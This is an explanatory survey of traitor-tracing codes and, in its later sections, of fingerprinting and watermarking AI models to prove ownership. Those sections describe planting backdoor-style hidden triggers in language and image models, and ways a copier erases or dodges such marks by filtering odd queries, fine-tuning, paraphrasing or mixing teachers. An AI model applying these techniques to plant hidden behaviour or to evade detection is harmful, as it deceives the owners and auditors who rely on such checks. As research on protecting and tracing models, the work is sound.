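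The same trick works against any code with two symbols. If a copy has, at each marked place, the symbol that is more common among three recipients' copies, any two of the three could have produced it. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* mentions codes that identify a colluder with certainty, but these need more than two versions of each marked place, and one of them works against at most two colluders. Boneh and Shaw instead choose the codewords partly at random, hide the random choices from the recipients, and accept a small probability of error.

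### How a Tardos code identifies colluders

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the codeword length to roughly the square root of what Boneh and Shaw needed. He also proved that, for reasonable error rates, no code can improve on his by more than a constant factor. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. For each place in the codeword, the owner picks a secret bias p between 0 and 1. The choice favours values near 0 or 1. (Tardos sets p = sin² r, where r is uniformly random between 0 and π/2, excluding a small margin at each end.)
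2. Each recipient's symbol at that place is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
3. When a leaked copy turns up, the owner looks at the places where it has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.
4. The owner accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

Sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy therefore raises a recipient's score much more than sharing a common one. A matching 1 adds almost 10 points if p = 0.01, but only a third of a point if p = 0.9.

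The points balance so that an innocent recipient's expected score is zero. Each place adds a variance of at most 1, so over m places an innocent score has a standard deviation of at most √m. Tardos chose the distribution of biases so that the colluders' choices where their copies differ have almost no effect on their combined expected score. The places where their copies all have the same symbol expose them, because the marking assumption prevents them from changing those symbols. Their combined score averages a little under m/3, so c colluders average about m/(3c) each. For them to stand out, m/(3c) must be well above √m, so m must be well above 9c². The required length therefore grows with the square of the coalition's size.

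Tardos's original length is m = 100c²k and the threshold is 20ck, where k is the natural logarithm of n/ε, rounded up. The number of recipients is n, and ε is the acceptable probability of accusing any innocent person. For 1,000 recipients and a false-accusation probability of at most 1 in 1,000, n/ε is a million and k is 14.

| Largest coalition | Codeword length | Score that leads to an accusation | Average colluder's score | Standard deviation of an innocent score |
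|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,600 | 840 | about 1,400 | at most 112 |
| 10 | 140,000 | 2,800 | about 4,500 | at most 374 |

The number of recipients matters much less than the size of the coalition. With a million recipients instead of a thousand, k rises only from 14 to 21. If more people collude than the owner planned for, the owner is more likely to miss them, but the limit on false accusations still holds because an innocent recipient's codeword wasn't used to make the leaked copy.

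Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, found that Tardos had set several constants arbitrarily and that codewords about a quarter as long would work. These codewords have roughly 3,150 places for three colluders and 35,000 for ten. Blayer and Tassa shorten them further by letting the owner set the risk of missing every colluder separately from the risk of accusing an innocent recipient. Later improvements still leave the length proportional to the square of the number of colluders, a scaling that Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012), in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, describe as asymptotically optimal.

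These lengths rule out many uses, because a mark that is hard to remove takes up a lot of material. A two-hour film with one mark per second holds 7,200 marks, enough for three colluders at the shorter length but far too few for ten. The parcel program is too small for either.

### Making the sharer pay

The owner has to find a copy before tracing it. Zhandry notes that the owner may never discover a pirate decoder if the traitor and the buyer are secretive enough. In *self-enforcing* schemes, sharing harms the sharer directly, whether or not the owner finds out.

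Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Digital Signets* (1996). They accept that, without tamper-proof hardware, cryptography can't stop a legitimate customer from capturing and redistributing content. Their scheme instead discourages customers from passing on a key. A customer registers something private, such as a credit card number, and receives a matching number called a *signet*. A public function combines the two numbers with data sent alongside the content to produce what the customer needs to decrypt it. To let someone else decrypt the content, the customer must either give them both numbers, including the credit card number, or send them the function's output, which is about as long as the content itself.

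A customer who hands over the short key reveals their credit card number to the recipient. The scheme assumes that the function is *incompressible*, meaning that nobody can compress its output into a short message without revealing the number. It assumes too that the customer wouldn't trust the recipient with the number, so it does little to stop sharing within a family. It also doesn't stop anyone from sending the whole film.

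Kiayias and Tang (2013), in *How to Keep a Secret*, consider someone who shares the use of their own decryption or signing key, perhaps through a device that works only some of the time. An authority that certifies public keys embeds the owner's private data, encrypted, in their public key. Anyone who obtains a program or device that performs the key's function, even if it works only partly or is heavily disguised, can use it to unlock the data. The penalty for sharing is again the exposure of private data. The scheme needs the authority to check that the data is genuine and keep it confidential.

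*Traitor Deterring Schemes* (Kiayias and Tang, 2015) extends the idea to broadcasts with many subscribers, some of whom may collude. The collateral can be bitcoin, in which case whoever finds the hidden data can spend the subscriber's deposit. Anyone who receives a pirate decoder can recover the collateral of at least one traitor by querying it. This works only if the deposit stays in place, so the owner must lock it or at least check that the subscriber hasn't emptied the account before selling the key. Zhandry's result about dissidents is also a problem here. Since querying a decoder is enough to recover the collateral, someone who gets an honest subscriber to respond to test messages may be able to take that subscriber's deposit too.

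The same work shows that the scheme can deter traitors who send up to about log λ/λ of the content's size, where λ is the security parameter, but that no scheme can deter those who send more than about log² λ/λ. For λ = 128, with base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, these limits are roughly 5% and 38%. A traitor willing to send a large part of the film can therefore keep the collateral.

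Custos, a start-up that grew out of research at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, hides a different bitcoin key in each advance copy of a film or e-book and offers pirates free software that searches for the keys. A pirate who finds a key can claim the bitcoin it unlocks, and because bitcoin payments are public, the claim shows which copy leaked. The reward gives pirates a reason to look for leaked copies, so the studio doesn't have to.

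### When the colluders can betray one another

In *secret sharing*, an owner divides a secret among n holders so that any t of them can reconstruct it, while fewer than t learn nothing. Sealed bids can be protected this way, because no single holder can open one early. But t holders who collude can open it in private and leave no evidence. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out that t holders of a shared decryption key can sell a working key without risk, because it reveals nothing about who sold it. They and others have designed traceable versions, including one in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022), but to trace a leak the owner still has to get hold of the program that the colluders made.

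*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the colluders a way to inform on each other. The scheme uses a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules.

1. Each holder puts a deposit into the contract.
2. The owner distributes the shares and sets a date before which the holders must not reconstruct the secret.
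3. Reconstructing the secret takes an enormous number of hash computations. A colluder who does them ends up with a record of the inputs, which can serve as proof that others took part.
4. If such a proof reaches the contract before the date, the contract confiscates the deposit of the holder it accuses.

The hash computations stop colluders from using *multiparty computation*, which lets several machines compute an answer together without any of them seeing the others' inputs. Without the hashes, colluders could learn the secret this way and nobody would have anything to report. Hashes are quick to compute on one machine but far slower to compute jointly, and the scheme assumes that colluders can't jointly compute enough of them in the time available. It also assumes that no single party controls t or more holders, since that party could reconstruct the secret alone, with no one to inform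 on them.

If the colluders reconstruct the secret with probability p, at least one of them will have a valid proof with probability close to p or higher. A colluder who has a proof may not use it, so the owner may have to reward informers, perhaps with part of the confiscated deposits. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme to cover colluders who rely on a trusted third party, such as another smart contract. Their version also doesn't require honest holders to compute any hashes jointly, whereas under the 2024 scheme ten holders would have to compute 12,800 at a security parameter of 128.

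### From the recipient's copy to the recipient

Suppose a tracing code correctly matches a film on a pirate site to subscriber 640's codeword. Subscriber 640 may have uploaded the film, or someone may have stolen it from them. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* describes how a pirate might hack a decoder and extract its key to build a pirate decoder. The owner can trace the pirate decoder to the key's registered user, but the test gives the same result whether that user sold the key or had it stolen. The tracing code's 1 in 1,000 error rate measures only how often the code picks out the wrong copy, so it doesn't include thefts.

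Theft is a bigger problem for self-enforcing schemes, because the penalty applies before anyone can investigate. A thief who takes a laptop containing a decryption key might also get the owner's credit card number or bitcoin. *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, by Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest, offers a partial solution in which travellers create short-term keys for their laptops and keep the long-term key elsewhere. Secret sharing with snitching guarantees that nobody can frame an honest holder, but its definition of "honest" excludes anyone whose machine an attacker controls. A holder who has been hacked can therefore lose their deposit without doing anything wrong.

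The recipient is often an organisation. If a studio sends an advance copy to a newspaper, the codeword identifies only the newspaper, where a dozen people may have had access to the file. A courier or one of the studio's own technicians could also have copied it before it arrived. To narrow down the suspects, the owner needs other evidence, such as access logs or the building exit records that Grier suggested checking.

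Owners can still act on a trace without knowing who was responsible. *Protecting Cryptographic Keys* describes trace-and-revoke schemes, in which the owner finds the keys in a pirate decoder and stops them from unlocking future content. Revoking a key makes sense even if it was stolen from the subscriber, because it has leaked either way and the owner can issue a new one. Fining or prosecuting the subscriber requires much stronger evidence.

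The owner is also a possible source of the leak. In an ordinary tracing code, the owner generates every codeword and can make a copy that carries any customer's mark. A dishonest owner, or an employee with access to the list of codewords, could release a copy with a customer's codeword and then claim to have found it. The code's guarantee against false accusations protects customers only from each other.

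*Asymmetric fingerprinting* prevents this by giving the customer a mark that the owner doesn't know:

1. The customer picks a long random number and signs a *commitment* to it, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The owner and the customer run a cryptographic protocol that embeds the number in the customer's copy. The owner sees neither the number nor the finished copy.
3. If the owner later finds a leaked copy, they extract the number and show it to a judge together with the signed commitment.

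The judge checks that the number matches the commitment. The owner could not have guessed a 128-bit number, so it must have come from a copy that originated with the customer. Some versions also keep the customer anonymous until the mark is found in a leaked copy. Combining these schemes with a tracing code is harder because the owner has to score suspects without knowing their full codewords.

The protection fails if the owner can access the customer's copy in some other way, for instance through playback software the owner supplied. It also doesn't help a customer whose copy someone stole, because the stolen copy contains the secret number and the customer can no longer argue that the owner might have produced it.

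## Marks planted in AI models

A studio that finds a leaked film online can download it and read the codeword, but someone who steals an AI model can keep the file on their own servers and sell only its answers. The owner then never sees the weights, so the mark has to show in the answers. A *model fingerprint* is a secret set of inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in unusual ways. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it some of these inputs, as any customer could.

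The technique comes from *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that attackers plant in a model by tampering with its training. In 2018, Adi and colleagues were among the first to use a backdoor as a mark of ownership in image classifiers. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues describe such methods as forcing a model to learn unnatural labels for distinctive inputs. For instance, an owner might train a classifier to label one abstract pattern as a teapot. A separately built classifier would be unlikely to give the pattern that label.

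### Making and checking a fingerprint

With language models, the inputs can be ordinary questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, give the example of "What is the official language of Germany?" Most models answer "German". The owner trains theirs to answer "Deutsch", which makes sense but is unusual. The full procedure has four steps:

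1. The owner writes a set of secret questions. They should read like customers' questions, because a copier can refuse to answer anything that looks odd.
2. The owner picks an unusual answer to each question and trains the model on these pairs, mixing in ordinary text so that its other behaviour changes as little as possible.
3. The owner sends some of the questions to the suspect model and counts the answers that match.
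4. The owner calculates how likely an unrelated model would be to match that often by accident.

Suppose the owner asks n questions, and an unrelated model has probability p of matching on each. The probability of at least m matches is then

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. Take 5 matches in 10 questions, with p = 1/1,000. There are 252 ways to choose the five, so the main term is 252 × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁵, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. The chance of six or more matches adds less than a thousandth to this. An accident of this kind would happen about once in four trillion tests.

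Like the earlier calculation for several planted pennies, this one assumes that accidental matches are independent. If all ten planted answers were German words, a rival that trained its model mostly on German text might match several of them by chance. In the extreme case where one match guarantees all the others, the probability of five matches is 1 in 1,000, the same as for one.

The owner can make the matches independent by choosing the answers at random. For each question, the owner lists k plausible answers and secretly draws one, independently of the other draws. An unrelated model then gives the chosen answer with probability at most 1/k, and its matches are independent because the draws are, even if it was trained on similar data.

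The drawback is a much higher p. Nasery and colleagues use k = 3, and a model that always gave one of the three candidates would match on at least five of ten questions about 20% of the time. The real risk is probably far lower. Before fingerprinting, their model gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.014, and if that figure held for every question, the chance would be about 1 in 8 million. But the figure comes from one model, and applying it to a rival's model means assuming independence again. An owner who wants to rely only on the random draws needs many more questions. With 1,000 questions and more than 500 matches, Nasery and colleagues' bound puts the chance of an accident below 1 in 10²⁴, even if each question has a one-in-three chance of matching.

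### Thousands of fingerprints in one model

Earlier schemes planted at most about 100 pairs of questions and answers. If the questions are ordinary English and the answers are random words, the model's performance falls significantly beyond 256 pairs, because each pair forces the model to give an answer it would otherwise almost never produce. Using strings of random words as questions avoids most of the damage, but a copier can easily filter out such questions.

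Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are unlikely but not absurd. For each question, they rank the possible next words by the probability the model gives them, skip the top words that together account for 80%, and draw one of the next three. As safeguards during training, they repeatedly average the new weights with the original ones and mix in text that the original model generated.

With this method they planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, without a significant drop on a standard set of benchmarks. They then tested how well the pairs survive *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data, using a public set of instructions and answers. The results for 1,024 pairs show how much depends on the choice of answers:

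| Planted answers | Safeguards in training | Benchmark score | Pairs that survive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random words | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unlikely but sensible words | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unlikely but sensible words | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The safeguards improve performance but make the mark easier to erase. A smaller share of pairs also survives as their number grows, though more than 60% of 8,192 survived.

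Fine-tuning therefore causes missed detections. If 60% of the pairs survive, ten questions produce six matches on average, but about one test in six produces fewer than five. With twenty questions, only about one test in 3,000 does. If the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 1,000 per question, the chance of five accidental matches in twenty questions is still about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

Asking more questions uses up the supply of question-and-answer pairs, because a pair may be worthless once the owner has shown it to anyone. Xiong, Wu and colleagues describe in *iSeal* how this could happen in a lawsuit. To prove ownership, the owner has to show the accused copier at least one question and its planted answer. The copier can pass them to others who hold the same stolen model, and those people can block the question or train the answer away before the owner takes them to court. Nasery and colleagues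 plan for the worst case, in which each pair is public after a single test. With 8,192 pairs, an owner could still run about 400 tests of twenty questions each.

A large supply of pairs also lets an owner give each recipient a different selection, which works like a tracing code. In a simulation with 2,048 recipients, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify at least one member of a three-person coalition almost every time.

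### Fingerprints against a determined copier

Even an honest customer might fine-tune a model on public data. A copier who expects a test can do much more, because every answer passes through their own servers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against such a copier, including the scalable one, which some of the same researchers had designed. The copier has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret pairs. They can alter the model or its answers, as long as it remains useful to customers. They have no other model of the same quality, or they would have little reason to steal this one. The owner can only send queries.

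Against eight of the ten schemes, the best attack made every fingerprint check fail. These included Instructional Fingerprinting, whose checks had all succeeded before the attack. The failure rate was 94% for EditMF, which plants invented facts about nonexistent novels, and 65% for a scheme that watermarks answers about one subject, such as health. The attacks typically reduced the model's benchmark performance by less than 10%. The claim in the paper's abstract of a complete bypass of all ten schemes is too strong for EditMF and the watermarking scheme. Some of the 100% failure rates also depend on how strictly the owner checks. For FPEdit, one of the eight schemes, the rate was about 90% when the owner accepted the planted answer anywhere in the response.

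A watermark test that fails on 65% of queries can still expose the copier. The test used 100 queries and counted a query as a success if an unmarked answer would score that high less than 1% of the time. An innocent model should therefore produce about one success, but the attacked copy produced about 35. If the queries were independent, the chance of an innocent model producing that many would be below 10⁻⁴³. They aren't fully independent, because every answer uses the same secret watermark, but the owner would still have a strong case. The attack did weaken the evidence from individual answers, raising the median probability of seeing such a strong watermark by accident from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05.

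The schemes that failed completely are harder to defend, although the tests used only 16 or 128 pairs. If none of 16 pairs survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), or 2.3% for 128 pairs. A 2% survival rate could be enough for an owner with thousands of pairs, because a thousand questions would give about 20 matches, compared with one from an innocent model if accidental matches really are as rare as 1 in 1,000. So these results don't show that a very large supply of pairs would fail. But they give no reason to expect any pairs to survive, and an attack that works on a whole type of fingerprint may work on all 24,576.

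Nasery and colleagues make four recommendations. Secret questions should look like ordinary ones. The planted answers shouldn't stand out in the probabilities the model computes, and the owner's check shouldn't require the model to repeat a memorised answer exactly. The question-and-answer pairs should be independent, so that a copier can't discover the pattern by experimenting with the model. The second recommendation is difficult to follow. A model gives a memorised answer with unusual confidence, which helps the copier find it, but an answer planted less firmly is more likely to disappear in fine-tuning.

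iSeal, which appeared at a 2026 conference, follows the third recommendation. The owner registers the model with an authority, which picks a secret key and some texts. An encoder built from the key scrambles each text, and the owner trains the model to unscramble them. In a dispute, a judge sends a scrambled text to the suspect model and measures how similar the response is to the original. An error-correcting code repairs responses that the copier has altered. Xiong and colleagues argue that a copier who learns one pair can't remove the rest, because the model has learned a general way of unscrambling.

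In tests by iSeal's developers on 12 models, every iSeal check succeeded under more than ten kinds of attack, while the success rates of two earlier schemes fell as low as 0%. Planting the mark lowered one model's score on a language benchmark from 59% to 56% and another's from 64% to 55%. The scheme requires everyone to trust the authority and the judge. It also does not follow the first recommendation, because a scrambled text looks nothing like a customer's question. Nasery and colleagues found that copiers could recognise and refuse the unnatural queries of several other schemes with almost no loss of useful service.

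### Stains and locks

Fingerprinting by training takes time and can change the model in ways the owner didn't intend. In work presented at a 2025 computer-vision conference, Sutton and colleagues instead edit a few weights directly. They call a mark made this way a *stain*. In an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. The owner replaces one of the network's internal units with a *detector* that responds to a randomly chosen combination of features.
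2. The network computes so many features that an ordinary image is very unlikely to have this combination, so the detector stays silent.
3. The owner uses an optimisation program to find an artificial image, the *trigger*, that activates the detector strongly.
4. The owner connects the detector to the next layer so that the trigger makes the model predict a class of the owner's choice.

The owner can then run a suspect model on the trigger and check whether it predicts that class. Since none of this requires training or data, a company can sell one model to many customers and give each copy its own stain.

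Sutton and colleagues tried the method on two widely used image classifiers and two object detectors. No ordinary image activated a planted detector more strongly than the trigger did. They also derive a guarantee that an owner can calculate from test data. If none of 10,000 independent inputs sets off the planted detector, the guarantee is that fewer than about 2% of all such inputs will. This limits how often the stain could disturb normal use. Before accusing anyone, an owner needs to know how likely an unrelated model is to give the planted answer to the trigger, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

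A *lock* uses the same kind of detector to stop an unauthorised copy from working. The owner adds a *disruptor*, which corrupts the model's calculations so that its predictions become useless. An authorised user puts a small trigger patch in the corner of every image. The patch activates the detector, whose signal cancels the disruptor. In most tests, unlocked models performed nearly as well as the originals.

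A stained model still works for a thief, but the owner can identify it later. A locked model is of little use to a thief without the patch, but the lock does not identify a thief who has the patch. The same patch works on any image, so one unlocked image is enough to reveal it.

If a stain's detector is a separate unit, a copier may notice that it does nothing on ordinary images and delete it, which removes the stain. Sutton and colleagues therefore offer a version that adds the detector to a unit the model already uses. Deleting a lock's detector doesn't help the copier, because the disruptor stays on. They say that, in their experience, even a lightly disguised lock is hard to find in the weights, but they leave methods of disguise largely to later work. They also acknowledge that a thief can easily add a new stain to a finished model and claim to own it.

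### Comparing models that carry no planted mark

An owner who planted nothing may still be able to show that two models are related, if both sets of weights are available. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the random weights from which training starts. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of internal units, and anyone can shuffle their order, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. The random starting weights therefore determine each unit's position. The unit in position 17 of a fine-tuned copy is usually still similar to the unit in position 17 of the original, whereas units in the same position in two separately trained models have no special connection.

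The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks how often their positions agree. If the models are unrelated, every possible pairing is equally likely, which gives an exact probability for any amount of agreement. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. For these, the probability of so much agreement by chance was too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

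Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but some separately trained models made predictions closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did. The weight test also protects innocent developers better. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

A copier can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units. A second version pairs the units twice, using two different sets of weights in each layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. This version also identified every related pair, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It doesn't give an exact probability, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much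 as exact probabilities would be.

Weight tests are little use against someone who sells only a model's answers and keeps its weights private. A court could order them to hand over the weights, but Xiong and colleagues warn that people could then make false claims to steal models. In another approach, which needs only queries, the owner searches for inputs to which the model already gives strange answers, such as a string of characters that makes it say the sun rises in the north. But anyone who can query the model can find such inputs, including someone who wants to falsely claim the model as their own. The inputs are also usually gibberish, which a copier can filter out.

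| Method | Planting needed | Access to the suspect model | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Yes | Queries | The suspect model probably descends from one with the owner's mark |
| Weight comparison | No | Weights | The two models are related, but not which came first |
| Search for existing quirks | No | Queries | The suspect model shares unusual behaviour with the owner's |

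Only the planted fingerprint can show which of two models was derived from the other, and only if the owner can prove that they planted it before the suspect model existed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell whether one model was fine-tuned from the other or both came from a common ancestor. They applied it to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and found that Miqu was related to Meta's Llama 2-70B. The result doesn't show who leaked Miqu. It also would have been the same if Meta had built its model from Mistral's, so other evidence, such as release dates, is needed to show which model came first.

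The weight test also misses distillation. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random weights, so a distilled copy counts as independent however much of the original's behaviour it reproduces.

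## Marks that pass into a model trained on the answers

In distillation, the copier trains a new model, the *student*, on the answers of the original, the *teacher*. A stain in the teacher's weights does not pass to the student. A model fingerprint usually doesn't either, because a copier who asks ordinary questions will rarely ask one of the secret ones.

To mark a distilled copy, the owner has to put the mark into the original model's ordinary answers. The mark must be faint enough that customers don't mind it and frequent enough that the student model learns it.

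### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token accordingly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark in 2023 that adjusts these scores, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how it works:

1. Before each token, the owner's software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
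2. The generator puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a *green list*. The other tokens are red.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual.
4. To check a text, the owner recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens.

With δ = 3, each green token becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the red ones. If the green tokens had a combined chance of 25%, it rises to 87%. But if the model gave a red token a 99.9% chance, the green tokens' chance rises only from 0.1% to about 2%. The watermark therefore shows up where several words would do, and hardly at all in a date or a line of standard code. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial language model, warns that some of a model's preferences look exactly like such a watermark to anyone probing its responses for one.

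For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

Suppose γ = 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens contains 90 green ones. Unmarked text would contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Under the normal curve, the chance of unmarked text containing at least 90 green tokens is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The exact binomial calculation gives 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 20 times as high. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), this gap causes the z-score to produce more false positives than expected, and the binomial calculation is itself strictly valid only if each token joins the green list independently, whereas the original scheme fixes the size of the list.

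### What the student inherits

If the green list depends on the two preceding tokens, the same key always produces the same list after the words "in the". The teacher's answers therefore overuse words from that list after "in the", and a student that imitates them will do the same. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls watermarked text *radioactive* if training on it leaves a trace that the owner can detect in the student.

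Researchers had Llama-2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The watermark made little difference to Llama-1's performance, so a copier would have no obvious sign of it.

The trace exists only for word sequences that were common in the training text, so running the usual watermark test on whatever the student writes works badly. Sander and colleagues instead prompt the student with questions like those the copier probably used, and score only the sequences that the teacher often produces. If they can see the student's probabilities for the next token, they feed it watermarked text and check which words it favours at each point. The strength of the evidence depends on this access and on whether the owner has kept the answers that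 the copier used:

| What the owner sees of the student | Owner has the copier's training answers | Watermarked share of training text | Chance of such a result without that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Next-token probabilities | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

Each answers-only test scored 600,000 tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 queries. The owner doesn't need a precise record of which answers the student was trained on. With 5% of the training text watermarked and access to the student's probabilities, the test still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1% of the recorded answers had been used in training.

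If done carelessly, this test would implicate innocent developers. The prompts contain watermarked text, so a model that repeats phrases from its prompt also repeats the watermark. When Sander and colleagues did not correct for this, a student model that had never trained on watermarked text produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The false positives stopped when they counted each sequence only once and skipped any that had appeared in the prompt.

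Later training weakens the trace. When 10% of a student model's training text was watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students trained to reproduce a watermark lose the ability when fine-tuned on normal text. The two findings may be compatible, because a trace too faint to detect in a single answer can still be detected over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

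### Paraphrase and mixed teachers

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained student models on 200,000 answers from a watermarked teacher and tried to remove the inherited mark. Even before any removal attempt, how detectable the mark was depended heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. In samples of a million tokens, the probability of getting the result by chance was below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ with one preceding token and about 10⁻²³ with two. With three it was 0.14, too high to count as evidence of the mark. There are far more three-token sequences than single tokens, so the student sees each one too rarely to learn its green list.

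The same tests covered SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind has built into its Gemini chatbots. It generates candidate tokens and runs them through a tournament that favours some over others. When it used the two preceding tokens, it left no detectable trace in the student model. A watermark that works well for recognising a model's text can therefore fail to identify a model trained on that text.

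The next table gives the results for one preceding token and samples of 30,000 tokens. The percentages show how each treatment changed the student's score on a conversation benchmark.

| What the copier does | Green list: chance of result | Green list: score | SynthID-Text: chance of result | SynthID-Text: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | – | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | – |
| Paraphrases the training text | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | −15% | 0.015 | −28% |
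| Paraphrases it to counter the watermark | 0.74 | −26% | 0.45 | −33% |
| Corrects the student's output | 0.012 | +1% | 0.044 | −3% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the last two methods remove the watermark thoroughly. That seems too strong for the last one. With the green list, the chance of getting the result without a watermark fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000, as it would if a weak trace remained. If the trend continued, the chance would be below 10⁻¹⁰ at 300,000 tokens, and Sander and colleagues scored twice that many. Paraphrasing to counter the watermark seems to remove it completely, but it lowers the student's score by a quarter.

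The owner can't rely much on this trade-off, because it disappears when the green list depends on two preceding tokens. In that case, correcting the output left no evidence even in a million tokens, and the student's conversation score fell by only 3%. The experiments also covered just one teacher and two fairly small students.

A copier can lose the mark without trying to, by training on answers from more than one teacher. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from each of two teachers, one watermarked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text. The evidence for both marks weakened: the probability of getting the result by chance rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green list and from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. When the two teachers used green lists with opposite keys, so that one's green tokens were the other's red ones, both marks vanished. Opposite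 keys are an extreme case, but detection also became harder with random keys as the number of teachers grew, while the student's performance stayed about the same.

### Marking an image classifier's answers

An image classifier returns a label, so its owner can't mark the answers by adjusting their wording. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to mark the labels without retraining the classifier. The owner makes trigger images by splicing together pictures from two classes, and wants any copy of the classifier to give these images a chosen label, such as "truck".

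The copier won't send spliced images, so it isn't obvious how a copy could learn this. Xu and colleagues explain that the mark travels through partial resemblance. Ordinary images that look slightly like the triggers get answers that lean slightly towards "truck", and the student learns that more resemblance means more "truck". Their system creates this pattern as the answers go out:

1. It compares each incoming image with the triggers, using the features that the classifier computes internally, and gives it a similarity s between 0 and 1.
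2. It mixes the classifier's scores with the scores of a real truck image, which get a weight of s^α, where α is greater than 1.
3. With probability s^β, where β is also greater than 1, it replaces the answer with "truck" outright.

If β = 2, an image with similarity 0.1 gets the wrong label 1% of the time, and one with similarity 0.5 does 25% of the time. The random replacement matters when customers see only a label and no scores, because one label carries too little information to pass on the mark, but thousands form a pattern. Since the classifier itself doesn't change, the owner can switch the mark on or off at any time.

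Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that this cuts the number of samples needed for an ownership test from 12,000 to 200. In their abstract, the figures are 193,252 and 1,857. The number comes from the formula

N = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where d is the share of trigger images that the copy labels as the owner intended, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable rates of false positives and missed detections. The lower figure fits a success rate of 28%, which is the average of the worst results on four datasets, with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a missed detection. The higher one fits the worst single result, 20.4%, with risks of 0.01% and 1%. A one-in-twenty risk of accusing an innocent developer is too high, so an owner should plan for about 1,900 samples. That is still about a hundredth of what the earlier method needs by the same standard.

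The system also made stolen models less accurate. On a dataset of bird species, they averaged 39%, compared with 56% to 61% under four earlier schemes. All the tests used image classifiers, so they give little indication of whether the method would work for language models.

### Sentences planted in text

Writers and publishers can use the same principle without owning a model, by planting invented sentences known as copyright traps. In the most successful test that Meeus and colleagues ran, they divided the model's average surprise at a planted sentence by that of a second model that had never seen it. The AUC, for which 0.5 is guesswork, depended on both length and repetition:

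| Length of the trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The model went through this text twice, so it saw the most-repeated traps 2,000 times. Among the longest and most-repeated traps, less predictable sentences worked better, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least.

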